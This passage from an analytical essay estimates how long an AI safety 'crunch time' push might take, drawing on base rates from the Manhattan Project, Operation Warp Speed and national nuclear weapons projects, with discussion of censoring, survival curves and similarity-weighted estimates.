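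Dating the Manhattan Project from August 1942 leaves out about three years of earlier work. Popp and colleagues describe intensive research in that period at American and British universities and companies, which established the basic principles of a bomb. They think a well-organized, well-funded program could have done this research much faster, because small groups had carried out most of it on their own initiative. As evidence, they cite the memorandum by Frisch and Peierls, which apparently took only a few days.

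Ord's account agrees that time was wasted. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed away the British report on the feasibility of a bomb without showing it to his scientists. The Americans also went two years without considering a bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would work. The program was short of money too. By Ord's figures, it spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

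However, the few days that Frisch and Peierls needed are a poor guide to how much faster the groundwork could have gone. Frisch had his idea more than a year after the discovery of fission, and apparently nobody had reached it before him. More money does not reliably produce an idea sooner. Some of the experiments also had to be done in sequence. A group at Berkeley began looking for plutonium in the summer of 1940 and took until May 1941 to show that it splits more readily than uranium-235.

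If better management had cut the three years to one, the bomb would still have taken about four years. Popp and colleagues also allow four years in their most favorable timetable for a German plutonium bomb. Both estimates are much longer than 18 months, so the argument over the groundwork makes no difference to a forecast for the next 18 months.

### Operation Warp Speed: seven months or almost eighteen years

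The range is even wider for COVID-19 vaccines. In 2003, scientists identified the coronavirus that causes SARS and began studying vaccines against it. In 2005, Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and their colleagues reported a chemical change that kept synthetic messenger RNA (mRNA) from provoking a strong immune reaction, which later helped make mRNA vaccines practical. The genome of the new virus became public in January 2020, and the US government announced Warp Speed on May 15. The FDA authorized the first vaccine on December 11. By late May 2021, half of American adults were fully vaccinated.

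| Start of the clock | To the first authorization | To half of US adults vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the SARS coronavirus, 2003 | Almost 18 years | 18 years |
| Key mRNA result, 2005 | 15 years | Almost 16 years |
| Genome of the new virus, January 2020 | 11 months | 16 months |
| Announcement of Warp Speed, May 2020 | 7 months | 12 months |

*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, states that all six vaccine companies said earlier experience with their platforms (reusable technologies for making different vaccines) had helped with steps they would normally carry out for each new vaccine. One company had more than ten earlier animal safety studies on its platform and saw no need for separate ones on COVID-19. The first trials in people had begun by the end of March, at least six weeks before the program's announcement.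 Officials also chose candidates partly for their ability to enter large trials between July and November, so the seven-month figure describes vaccines that were already well advanced.

It also describes only the two fastest. Warp Speed backed six candidates, and the others took longer or never reached American patients.

| Candidate | Status at the end of January 2021 | US authorization | Months from the announcement |
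|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | Authorized | December 2020 | 7 |
| Moderna | Authorized | December 2020 | 7 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Large trials | February 2021 | 9 |
| Novavax | Large trials | July 2022 | 26 |
| AstraZeneca | Large trials | Never | None |
| Sanofi/GSK | Early trials | Never | None |

The last two succeeded outside the United States. Britain authorized the AstraZeneca vaccine in December 2020, and the European Union approved a later version of the Sanofi/GSK vaccine in 2022. Novavax's vaccine came too late for the emergency but still sold, and BioSpace's *4 Biotechs Caught Up in Uncertain COVID-19 Vaccine Landscape* attributes most of a sharp rise in the company's sales to it. An estimator has to decide beforehand whether success means authorization in the United States or in any country.

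The list of candidates is also debatable. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) describes a seventh vaccine, from Merck and the nonprofit IAVI, that received federal money outside Warp Speed. Its developers dropped it in January 2021 because it did not work well enough. The same review lists Pfizer/BioNTech among the companies that only sold doses to the government. Counting only the vaccines whose development the government funded would therefore remove the first success, Pfizer/BioNTech, and add a failure, Merck/IAVI. Officials had also planned to use a fourth platform, a weakened virus that can still multiply, but never announced a candidate.

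### Choosing the start

The window should start on the first date when an observer could have known, using only information available at the time, that it had opened. The estimator describes the opening event in general terms, such as "an urgent need exists and organized work on it has begun", and then looks for the earliest date in each case that fits the description.

For the atomic bomb, December 1938 is too early a start, because nobody could have known then that a wartime race would follow. August 1942 is too late, because an insider could have known almost three years earlier. The rule starts the window on October 21, 1939, when Europe was at war and an American government committee was meeting about uranium. This gives a duration of 5 years and 9 months.

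For the vaccines, January 2020 is a suitable start because developers had the genome of a new and dangerous virus, and GAO dates the first exploratory research to that month. A start in 2005 is too early because nobody knew that COVID-19 was coming, and May 2020 is too late because trials in people were already under way. Counting from January, the first authorization took 11 months.

A common error is to ignore the work done before the start date. It is reasonable to date the COVID-19 vaccine effort from January 2020, but a team without the previous 15 years of mRNA research might not have finished in 11 months. Adding those 15 years to the duration would also be a mistake, because the earlier researchers had no deadline and were not working on COVID-19. It is better to record what each program inherited next to its start date, so that a forecaster can judge whether the new effort will inherit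 as much. Eleven months may be a fair comparison if safety researchers enter crunch time with a method that needs only testing and scaling up, but it would be far too optimistic for a method that nobody has thought of yet.

The choice of start matters less when the question is whether a program delivered within a fixed period. The Manhattan Project had no bomb after 18 months, counting from either October 1939 or August 1942. Warp Speed had no authorized vaccine after six months and at least one after twelve, counting from either January or May 2020. The share of candidates that succeeded depends more on the start. Two of the six had US authorization twelve months after January 2020, and three did twelve months after May, because Janssen's was authorized in between. Trying at least two defensible starts is a useful way to check whether the answer changes.

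### Choosing the end

The window should end when the program reaches a result that its sponsors named in advance or when the deadline passes, whichever comes first. Warp Speed's stated goal was 300 million doses, with the first ones available by January 2021. It met the date for the first doses. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, about a fifth of the total, but the goal as GAO reports it gave no date for the rest. An estimator can fairly score the first doses as a success, but scoring the full 300 million would require a deadline that the sponsors never set.

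The Manhattan Project had no single target date. In May 1941, an American scientific committee said that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. Two months later, a British committee thought one could be ready in about two years. In March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944. The test of July 1945 was consistent with the first forecast but came about two years later than the second and more than six months later than the third. When forecasts conflict like this, it is safest to apply the same fixed period to every program.

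Targets set late in a program are a weak test because they are easy to hit. In August 1944, Bush told the Army's chief of staff that a uranium bomb would almost certainly be ready by August 1, 1945. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima five days after that date.

Some deadlines are events instead of dates. The refugee physicists who pressed for the Manhattan Project in 1939 were afraid that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered on May 7, 1945, ten weeks before the Trinity test. The project was therefore late if the deadline was the end of the war with Germany, but about a month early if it was the end of the whole war.

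An event deadline can also bring hindsight into the count. Popp and colleagues reason that German bombs could have changed the course of the war only if they were ready by the Normandy landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. That deadline is sensible for asking what Germany could have done, but nobody in Berlin in 1940 knew when the Allies would land. An estimator who measures the German project against June 1944 should say that the date comes from hindsight.

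A change of name or sponsor does not end the window if the work continues. GAO notes that the government stopped using the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021, when most of the vaccine candidates were still in trials. The German Army gave up its uranium project in the winter of 1941–42, but a civilian council continued it.

### Programs without a finishing date

Failed programs have no success date, so an estimator needs another way to record them. In the race to build a self-sustaining reactor, the Americans succeeded on December 2, 1942, 37 months after their committee first met. Reed recounts that the Germans never succeeded, and American troops captured their last pile 67 months after the German Army's first conference.

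Leaving the German duration blank gives an average of 37 months, based on one success. Entering 67 months would treat the capture of the pile as its completion. The correct entry is "no success in 67 months, then captured", which lets readers count the successes within any period up to 67 months. For example, one of the two projects had succeeded within 40 months, and the count was still one after 60 months.

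A case is censored if its outcome is still unknown when observation stops. GAO stopped updating its online tracker of the vaccines on August 5, 2021, almost 15 months after the announcement. By then, three candidates had US authorization and three did not. The three without it should each be recorded as "not authorized after almost 15 months". Counting them as failures would have been wrong about Novavax, and dropping them would give a success rate of 100 percent. A censored case still counts in full for any shorter period, so the tracker is enough to establish that three of the six were authorized in the first twelve months from May 2020.

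Merck's decision to drop its vaccine and the capture of the German pile were competing events rather than censoring, because neither project could succeed afterward.

Treating cancelled programs as censored, instead of counting them as unsuccessful, can raise the estimated success rate. Suppose sponsors start ten programs and cancel four after six months. By the end of the year, four of the other six have succeeded and two are still running. The chance that a program started under these conditions succeeds within a year is four in ten. Treating the cancelled programs as censored means assuming they would have done as well as the six that continued, which raises the estimate to two-thirds. That might be a fair estimate of the success rate without cancellations, but only if sponsors cancelled at random. They usually cancel the programs that are going badly, so two-thirds is probably too high.

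Censoring can cause the same problem when it is related to a program's prospects. GAO stopped tracking all candidates on the same day, so the cutoff did not favor strong or weak ones. But if a company stops publishing updates about one project, that project is probably doing badly.

### Which signal opens crunch time

To apply the start rule to crunch time, a forecaster needs a sign that AI has begun to greatly speed up its own development. Cotra discussed several in her interview with 80,000 Hours. Another is the amount of computation used to train a model, which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose as a trigger for pausing AI development.

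| Signal | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on standard tests | Companies already publish them | They level off near the top and overstate performance on real work |
| Computation used in training | A single number, fixed in advance | More efficient methods make any fixed threshold out of date |
| Share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews | Shows how much authority people have handed over | Companies were not reporting it when Cotra spoke |
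| Measured pace of research inside a company | Closest to what the forecaster wants to know | Appears late, and companies guard it |

Cotra doubts that test scores alone would persuade anyone to raise the alarm, because each generation of tests stops being useful and a perfect score on the current ones would not show that a system was dangerous. She prefers evidence from real work. She would rather know how often AI also reviews code than what share of it AI writes, a figure companies sometimes boast about, because progress is limited while people have to approve everything. The best evidence would be that a company was making discoveries faster than before, which she calls a "very late but also very clear signal".

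Training computation is easier to define, and regulators already use thresholds such as 10^25 operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold as methods improve. A forecaster using such a threshold would have to record the one in force at the time, because a later revision could move the start of the window. Training computation is also an indirect measure, since a company might automate much of its research without any single training run exceeding the threshold.

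A workable rule might start the window at the end of the first three-month period in which a leading company's measured pace of research was at least twice that of a year earlier. The factor of two is arbitrary, but it would be fixed in advance. Waiting for three months of data makes a false alarm less likely, but if a real acceleration left only twelve months, nine would remain when the window opened. The forecaster should also record every time the signal appears, including times when no explosive progress follows, because people will otherwise remember only the alarm that turned out to be right.

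### Whether outsiders would see it

Outsiders can miss a window completely. The American public learned about the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, when it had already succeeded. A few foreign experts found out earlier. Ord recounts that the Soviets worked out that the United States was building a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals.

An AI company could also keep its acceleration secret. Cotra thinks this is most likely if one company is far ahead, because it could keep its best systems for internal use and still sell products slightly better than its rivals'. She would like companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they have released a new product, along with evidence about how they use AI in their own work. Companies have reasons to resist, since revealing a fast pace of discovery would attract imitators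 and revealing a slow one would worry investors.

Staff might leak the news, but Cotra doubts that rumors in San Francisco would persuade governments to do anything that required sacrifice. She also thinks public disclosure would be much better than confidential reports to an agency, because the agency's small staff might struggle to interpret the evidence quickly and convince everyone else. Under the start rule, the window may therefore open earlier for a company's researchers than for the public.

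The window ends when the safety work reaches its stated result or when AI becomes too powerful to control. The second event may be hard to date even afterward, so a forecaster should make a separate estimate for each of several fixed periods, such as the six, twelve and eighteen months that Cotra mentions. An agreed slowdown would give researchers more time, but it depends on politics and belongs in a separate scenario. A forecaster who extended the deadline whenever more time seemed possible could never count a program as late.

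For outside groups, the window could open late and close early. Cotra expects the leading models to be on sale when crunch time begins but is unsure how long that will last. The leading company might stop selling its best systems, or demand for computing power might make them too expensive. Suppose insiders have twelve months. Outsiders learn of the acceleration three months in, a funder takes two more months to approve a large program, and outsiders lose access to the best models two months before the end. The outside program would then have five months to work, and the relevant figure would be the share of past programs that delivered within five months.

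## Counting every national project to build a nuclear weapon

Political scientists have spent decades identifying the countries that tried to build a nuclear weapon, including those that made little progress. Their lists are probably as complete as any record of large, secret technical projects will be. A forecaster can use them to calculate a success rate that accounts for failures, then check how much that rate varies between different researchers' lists.

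Most of these projects had a government's commitment and a lot of money, but few had an urgent deadline, so most were not crash programs in the full sense. The political scientist Vipin Narang says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an article about his 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb*, that only the United States and the Soviet Union really had Manhattan Projects.

### Seventeen projects and ten bombs

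*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a 2012 book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, contains a chart of 17 "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects. Hymans took most of them from a data set that Singh and Way (2004) built for *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*. He included only states that had decided to pursue a bomb, not those that had only explored the idea. He measured each project from that decision until the state first tested a weapon successfully, deployed an untested one, or gave up.

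| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Success |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | Success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Success |
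| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Success |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 when the chart was drawn | Uncertain |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average (7.6 according to the chart). Only three of the ten begun since then have succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Most experts had expected the later projects to do better, because the science was no longer secret and the equipment was easier to buy. None of the 17 projects produced a bomb in less than three years, though Hymans quotes two veterans of the American nuclear program, Thomas C. Reed and Danny Stillman, who wrote that any well-industrialized society with enough money and determination could do so.

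Iran was a censored case when Hymans drew his chart. In early 2013, Israeli intelligence thought Iran could have a bomb in 2015 or 2016 at the earliest. Narang's book, published 37 years after Hymans's start date for Iran, counts ten nuclear successes, not including Iran. He classes Iran among the "hedgers", countries that put the pieces of a weapons program in place without deciding to build a bomb. An Iranian bomb built after the book's publication would raise the overall total from ten of 17 to eleven, but would not change the count of successes within any period up to 37 years.

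### Ten successes out of how many?

Other scholars also count ten successes but disagree about the number of attempts. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found 31 countries that had at least explored the possibility of a weapons program. Harvard's summary of the paper puts the number that launched one at 17, while a nearly identical summary of Bleek's work on the website of a research center in Monterey puts it at 16. According to MIT, Narang counts at least 29 countries that made some effort and 19 that specifically tried to develop a bomb.

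*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) has a longer list, with 21 countries. Unlike Hymans's list, it includes Germany, Japan, Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Romania, but it leaves out Libya and Syria.

| What counts as an attempt | Countries | Share that got the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Launched a program (Bleek, lower figure) | 16 | 63% |
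| Dedicated project (Hymans) | 17 | 59% |
| Hymans's list plus Germany and Japan | 19 | 53% |
| Tried to develop a bomb (Narang) | 19 | 53% |
| Had a weapons program (Jo and Gartzke) | 21 | 48% |
| Made some effort (Narang) | 29 | 34% |
| At least explored the idea (Bleek) | 31 | 32% |

The 32 percent is a share of all the countries that explored nuclear weapons, including some that never tried to build one. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which draws on Bleek's work, counts a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders looked into whether a bomb was possible and desirable. Some of them decided against having one, which is different from trying and failing to build it. Bleek's figures are more useful when split into two stages. Of the 31 explorers, 17 (or 16) launched a program, a little over half, and about six in ten of those got a bomb. A forecaster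 who already knows that a program will start needs only the second rate.

The membership rule derived from the German case counts official orders to investigate a bomb as well as orders to build one. This rule is looser than Hymans's test and stricter than Bleek's widest one, so the success rate of the projects it counts is probably between 32 and 59 percent. Finding the exact rate would require checking each of the 31 countries.

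### Germany, Japan and the perfect early record

The perfect record before 1970 depends on leaving out Germany and Japan. Hymans says he changed Singh and Way's data by removing Argentina, counting Yugoslavia's 1974 project as a real pursuit, adding Syria and correcting North Korea's end date. None of these changes involves Germany or Japan, so their absence seems to come from the original data. His own definition would probably exclude them anyway. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans defines a dedicated project as one that followed "a clear commitment at the highest political levels to produce the bomb", and neither wartime government made such a commitment.

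Jo and Gartzke date Germany's program from 1941 because the Army's research office issued a patent for "nuclear reactor-bombs". This is hard to reconcile with their general rule of dating a program from when the country's highest decision maker authorized it. They date Japan's program from 1943, citing several events, including an order from War Minister Hideki Tojo to speed up the Army's research. The effort was still small, and the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Race for the Atomic Bomb* describes it as poorly organized and considerably smaller than Germany's.

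Adding both countries to Hymans's list lowers the early success rate from seven out of seven to seven out of nine, or 78 percent. Jo and Gartzke's list lowers it much further, because it also includes Sweden (from 1946), Yugoslavia (from 1948 or 1953) and Taiwan (from 1967). By their dates, 12 countries began before 1970 and seven of them succeeded, or 58 percent. Of the nine that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded, or 33 percent, counting North Korea's later success.

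Hymans writes that other lists show the same basic trends. Jo and Gartzke's list does show a decline, but a far weaker one. If the ten successes on Hymans's own list had fallen at random among its 17 projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about 0.6 percent of the time. Adding Germany and Japan raises the chance of at least seven early successes to about 5 percent. On Jo and Gartzke's list the corresponding chance is 24 percent, so the decline there could easily be luck.

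Some coders have also let a project's outcome influence whether it counts as an attempt. Singh and Way classed Yugoslavia's 1974 effort as merely exploratory even though President Tito had directly ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Hymans suspects they did so because "it never amounted to anything". Jo and Gartzke leave out Egypt, saying its ambitions never became an actual program because it failed to acquire large reactors. Where a country kept its program secret, they date its start to the year its nuclear activity noticeably increased, a rule that would miss any project that never grew. Hymans calls all such lists "quite unreliable". The remaining errors probably make success look too common, since a successful bomb is very hard to overlook.

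### Success by a deadline

Hymans's averages of seven and 17 years cover only the projects that succeeded. A forecaster with a deadline needs to know how many of all the projects, successful or not, had built a bomb by a given year.

| Years from the start | Successes | Share of Hymans's 17 | Share of 19, with Germany and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 6% | 5% |
| 5 | 3 | 18% | 16% |
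| 10 | 7 | 41% | 37% |
| 18 | 9 | 53% | 47% |
| 29 | 10 | 59% | 53% |

The ten successful projects took 10.5 years on average, but it took 18 years for more than half of all 17 projects to succeed. Using the average as the typical time to a bomb would therefore be much too optimistic.

The figures for five and ten years depend heavily on the choice of dates. If the American project is dated from October 1939, as the rule for windows suggested, the United States no longer counts as succeeding within five years, which leaves two of 17. Jo and Gartzke date the start of the Soviet project two years earlier than Hymans does, the South African project three years earlier and the British project five years earlier. They also date India's possession of a weapon from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly, instead of from its 1974 test. On their dates, one of 21 countries (5 percent)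 succeeded within five years and five (24 percent) within ten.

Requiring a test also changes some durations. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives 1998 as the date of Pakistan's first test, which would make its project 26 years long instead of 18. He gives 2006 for North Korea, but Hymans uses 2009 because he considers the 2006 test a failure.

No choice of dates gets any country from a decision to a bomb within a year. Zero successes in 17 tries does not mean that the chance is zero, though. If each project had a chance q of succeeding within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all 17 would miss is (1 − q)^17. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

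q = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

If the rate were above 16 percent, 17 misses in a row would happen less than one time in twenty, so 16 percent is the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent range. With 19 projects, the limit falls only to 15 percent. The range is wide even with a nearly complete list of cases because there have been so few. The limit accounts only for chance and assumes that the new effort is of the same kind as the old ones, which is doubtful for AI safety work.

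### What abandoned projects do to a survival curve

Statisticians often estimate how long something takes with a survival curve, which tracks the share of cases that have not yet succeeded. At each success, they multiply the previous share by the fraction of cases still under observation that did not succeed at that point. They exclude a case from later calculations once it drops out of observation. The table shows the result of treating abandoned nuclear projects as if they had merely dropped out of observation.

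| Year | Projects running until then | Successes that year | Estimated share still without a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 82% |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 71% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 56% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 44% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 33% |

By year 18 the curve puts the chance of success at 67 percent, although only nine of the 17 projects (53 percent) had succeeded. The estimate is higher because the calculation treats Syria, South Korea, Iraq, Brazil and Yugoslavia, which all gave up before year 18, as if they would have done as well as the rest.

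The gap grows with time because few projects are left. In year 29, North Korea's success raises the estimate to 83 percent if Iran's record stops at 26 years, as in Hymans's chart. Extending Iran's record to 37 years lowers the estimate to 78 percent. The actual share was 59 percent in both cases. The length of one country's record can move the curve by five points, which is a good reason to distrust its later years.

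If governments had abandoned their projects for reasons unrelated to progress, 67 percent would be about right for a project sure of continued support. Some cases look like that. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after the United States guaranteed its protection. Israeli jets bombed Syria's reactor when, in Narang's words, President Assad was "within weeks of the finish line", although a finished reactor is still some way from a bomb. Libya, by contrast, had made little progress when it gave up. It bought a complete set of enrichment equipment in 1997, and inspectors who came to remove it after 2003 found much of it still in the packing crates. The chance of success by year 18 is probably between 53 and 67 percent for a project that nobody will cancel. If cancellation is possible, 53 percent is the better estimate.

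### Iraq's attempt to build one bomb in a few months

Hymans's chart lists Iraq as a single nine-year project. Those years included a much shorter effort with a deadline only months away, which makes it more like crunch-time work than anything else in the chart.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013) recounts that two weeks later, Hussein Kamel returned from the front and launched a crash program to build a bomb. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had taken over the nuclear project in 1987. Iraq had produced no highly enriched uranium of its own, despite nearly a decade of work and about a billion dollars. The new plan was to make a single weapon from a small stock of reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied in the 1970s.

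The attempt ran into technical problems and made almost no progress, according to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. The American-led bombing of Iraq started in January 1991, about five months after the attempt began. During the war, the government made its leading nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields.

An estimator should record Iraq's crash program as "no success in five months, then stopped by war". The war was a competing event, so nobody can be sure what another year would have brought, but the program was already failing to meet its own goal of a bomb within months. Hymans has an interest in making Iraq look inept, since he uses it as a leading example of bad management. Many well-informed observers concluded after the war that Iraq had come within a few months of a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 1997 that Iraq could have had one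 by 1994 at the earliest without interference, but that estimate was for uranium Iraq enriched itself, so it does not settle how close the crash program came.

Iraq had two large advantages in August 1990: an organization that had worked on the problem for years and a supply of material. But it may have lacked firm support from the top. Hymans thinks Saddam had largely given up on his nuclear scientists by then, since he invaded Kuwait without waiting for a bomb. The case is therefore weaker evidence about what a fully backed crash program could do. Even so, the program had little to show after five months despite its head start, which is a warning for anyone who expects urgency to make up for unsolved technical problems.

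Lists of national projects do not show this failure separately. Adding it to the 17 as another case would break the rule about counting at a single level of detail, unless the estimator also counted other countries' final pushes separately. Los Alamos went from its reorganization in July 1944 to a successful test in a year. India's government, which had revoked its first explosives project in 1966, authorized another in 1972 and tested a device in 1974. Including Iraq, one of the three pushes succeeded within about a year and two within about two years. But these are the three best-known pushes, so the sample has the usual selection bias. Nobody appears to have compiled a full list that includes the pushes that failed.

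### Why the later projects did worse

Hymans blames management. In his account, nuclear projects run well when leaders give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Countries with strong professional bureaucracies tend to produce such leaders. In what he calls neopatrimonial states, where a strongman rules through personal loyalty, the leader can interfere at will and usually does, and he interferes more the more he wants the bomb.

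Hymans's best evidence is China, although it seems at first to contradict him. In the 1950s the country was poor, isolated and under Mao's personal rule, yet it tested a bomb in nine years, three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and chose experts for their skill instead of their politics. If Nie had only met the original target of 1967, the Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists from China's nuclear submarine project to work on farms, would have started before the bomb was ready.

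Hymans also gives reasons to doubt the more familiar explanations. The slowdown began in the 1970s, but the NPT's inspections were weak until the early 1990s. Lack of money does not explain it either, because the countries that built the bomb were poorer on average when they started than those that failed, with income per person of $3,773 against $5,520 in constant 1990 dollars. Most of the later countries had also run a research reactor before they decided to build a weapon, which the first three nuclear powers had not.

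McAllister, Chase and colleagues' 2013 *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* praises Hymans's book but questions how far its evidence goes. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union was a neopatrimonial state with the second-fastest project on record. He also thinks Hymans dismisses political will too quickly, since the speed of the American project is hard to explain without the war.

Using an index of government capacity, Fuhrmann identifies ten countries on Hymans's list as having neopatrimonial tendencies. Four of the ten got the bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with six of the other seven, which fits Hymans's theory. However, Fuhrmann's ten do not include the Soviet Union, and adding it changes the comparison to five of eleven against five of six. Hymans would remove India from the group because he considers its civil service strong. With so few cases, reclassifying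 one or two countries matters a good deal, and the people classifying them already know which projects succeeded.

Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, doubts that political meddling ruined the Iraqi project. Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they achieved little. Kampani puts more weight on the chief scientist's own authoritarian style and on Iraq's shortage of skilled people and industry. He also asks why the same government could build ballistic missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies and are "not destiny". He says he tried to hold political will roughly constant by studying only countries that had committed themselves to a bomb.

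Narang (2017) offers another explanation in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, arguing that a country's chances of getting a weapon depend on the strategy it chooses. Big powers can "sprint", a few countries shelter behind a powerful ally, and the rest have to hide. Most hiders get caught, as Iraq, Libya and Syria did, and only South Africa finished a weapon this way. On this view, many later projects failed because other countries stopped them, which would make their endings competing events more than technical failures.

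The success of all six sprinters is weaker evidence than it seems, because MIT's article describes them as big countries that could develop nuclear weapons independently "and did". A large country that sprinted and failed would be hard to fit into that category. The two accounts are also compatible, since a badly managed project takes longer and gives outsiders more time to find it.

### The limits of the list for short research tasks

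Much of the time in these projects went into producing nuclear material, which specialists generally consider the hardest step and which requires large industrial plants. Research on AI systems needs computers but may not need years of new construction. A forecaster who used zero in 17 as the success rate for a few months of research would be overlooking that the figure partly reflects the time needed for industrial production.

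In another respect, the record is too encouraging, because every government that started a nuclear project after August 1945 knew that a bomb was possible. Sixteen of the 17 projects on Hymans's list were therefore trying to repeat a result, and six of those still failed, with Iran unresolved. Safety researchers do not know that their problem can be solved, so the Manhattan Project is the only comparable case on the list in this respect.

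Hymans also measures each project from the government's decision to build a bomb, after much of the early research is over, to the end of the whole project, and gives no durations for the separate research problems in between. Some of those took very little time, as the Frisch and Peierls memorandum did, but people remember the quick results because they worked.

A base rate for short research tasks would have to come from records kept inside a project, such as monthly progress reports, in which scientists wrote down what they planned to do next before they knew whether it would work. The estimator would list every task with a stated aim, note when it began, and check whether a result appeared in a later report within three, six or twelve months. The estimator could start with the roughly 140 secret reports behind the German Army's review of February 1942. Those reports come from a project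 that failed, so the estimator would also need similar reports from one that succeeded.

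## Weighting the cases

Every project in the nuclear count had the same weight, so Israel's 15-year effort counted as much as the American one. Equal weights are reasonable when past cases are about equally relevant to the forecast, but crash programs differ greatly in how much they resemble a few months of AI safety work. With equal weights, a program that mostly built factories counts as much as one that mostly did research.

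The opposite approach is to use only cases that match the new one exactly. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, illustrate the difficulty using the example of a patient, Mary, who asks how likely an operation is to succeed. Her physician has many records, but the other patients differed from Mary in age, weight and blood pressure, and had different surgeons. If the physician keeps only the patients who match her in every respect, there may be none left. Similarly, no past crash program matches crunch time exactly.

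Similarity weights are a compromise. Let w be a case's weight and y its outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

weighted rate = sum(w × y) / sum(w)

The weighted rate equals the ordinary base rate when all cases have equal weight, and the rate among exact matches when those get a weight of 1 and all other cases get 0. Weights in between use every case but count the closer ones more. Only the ratios between weights affect the result, so doubling every weight leaves it unchanged.

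### The theory behind the formula

The idea comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*. They meant it for decisions in which people cannot easily list what might happen, let alone assign probabilities. The decision maker recalls how an act turned out in earlier problems and adds up the results:

score of an act = sum(similarity × utility)

Zero on the utility scale is a result the person would just settle for, so worse results count against the act.

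This score is not a probability, and it grows with repetition, so ten results slightly above zero can outscore two excellent ones. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) points out that the original theory also ranked each act only on its own record. A crunch-time safety program has no record, so its score would be zero. To learn from bomb and vaccine programs, a forecaster needs one of the later versions of the theory, which also count the results of similar acts.

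Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, turned the idea into a rule for probabilities. They started from conditions on how a person's beliefs should depend on the available cases, and proved that anyone who meets the conditions must be using a similarity-weighted average. The two main conditions are:

- **Invariance.** The order of the cases makes no difference. If recent cases deserve more weight, the date has to be one of the features that describe a case.
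- **Concatenation.** When two sets of cases are combined, the resulting probabilities lie between those that each set gives alone.

To explain the second condition, Gilboa and colleagues imagine that Mary consults two doctors who reason alike but have seen different patients. If both doctors think the operation will probably succeed, pooling their records should not lead them to expect failure.

The theorem needs at least three possible outcomes, such as success, technical failure and cancellation. Each set of probabilities is then a point in a triangle, and the proof finds the weights from the points where lines cross. With only success and failure, all the points lie on one line, so there are no crossings to use. Gilboa and colleagues cite their separate proof for two outcomes. Wang (2019), a comment also titled *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, extended the theorem to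 lists in which several cases give the same probabilities, as any two failures do.

To get from the theorem to the simple formula, Billot and colleagues also assume that an outcome that has never occurred has a probability of zero and that the names of the outcomes make no difference. None of this helps with choosing the weights, which they regard as an empirical question.

A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of its cases, so it cannot extend a trend beyond them. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which an event happened 10 percent of the time when a variable was 1, 20 percent when it was 2, and so on up to 40 percent at 4. Most people would predict 50 percent at 5, but the weighted average cannot exceed 40 percent. If crash programs do worse as deadlines shorten, and crunch time is shorter than any case on the list, the weighted success rate will be too high.

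The formula also assumes that the cases did not affect one another. Gilboa and colleagues know of no good way to assign an objective probability to another war in the Middle East, because each war changes the chance of the next. Bomb projects also influenced one another, since later governments knew that the American project had succeeded.

### What to score

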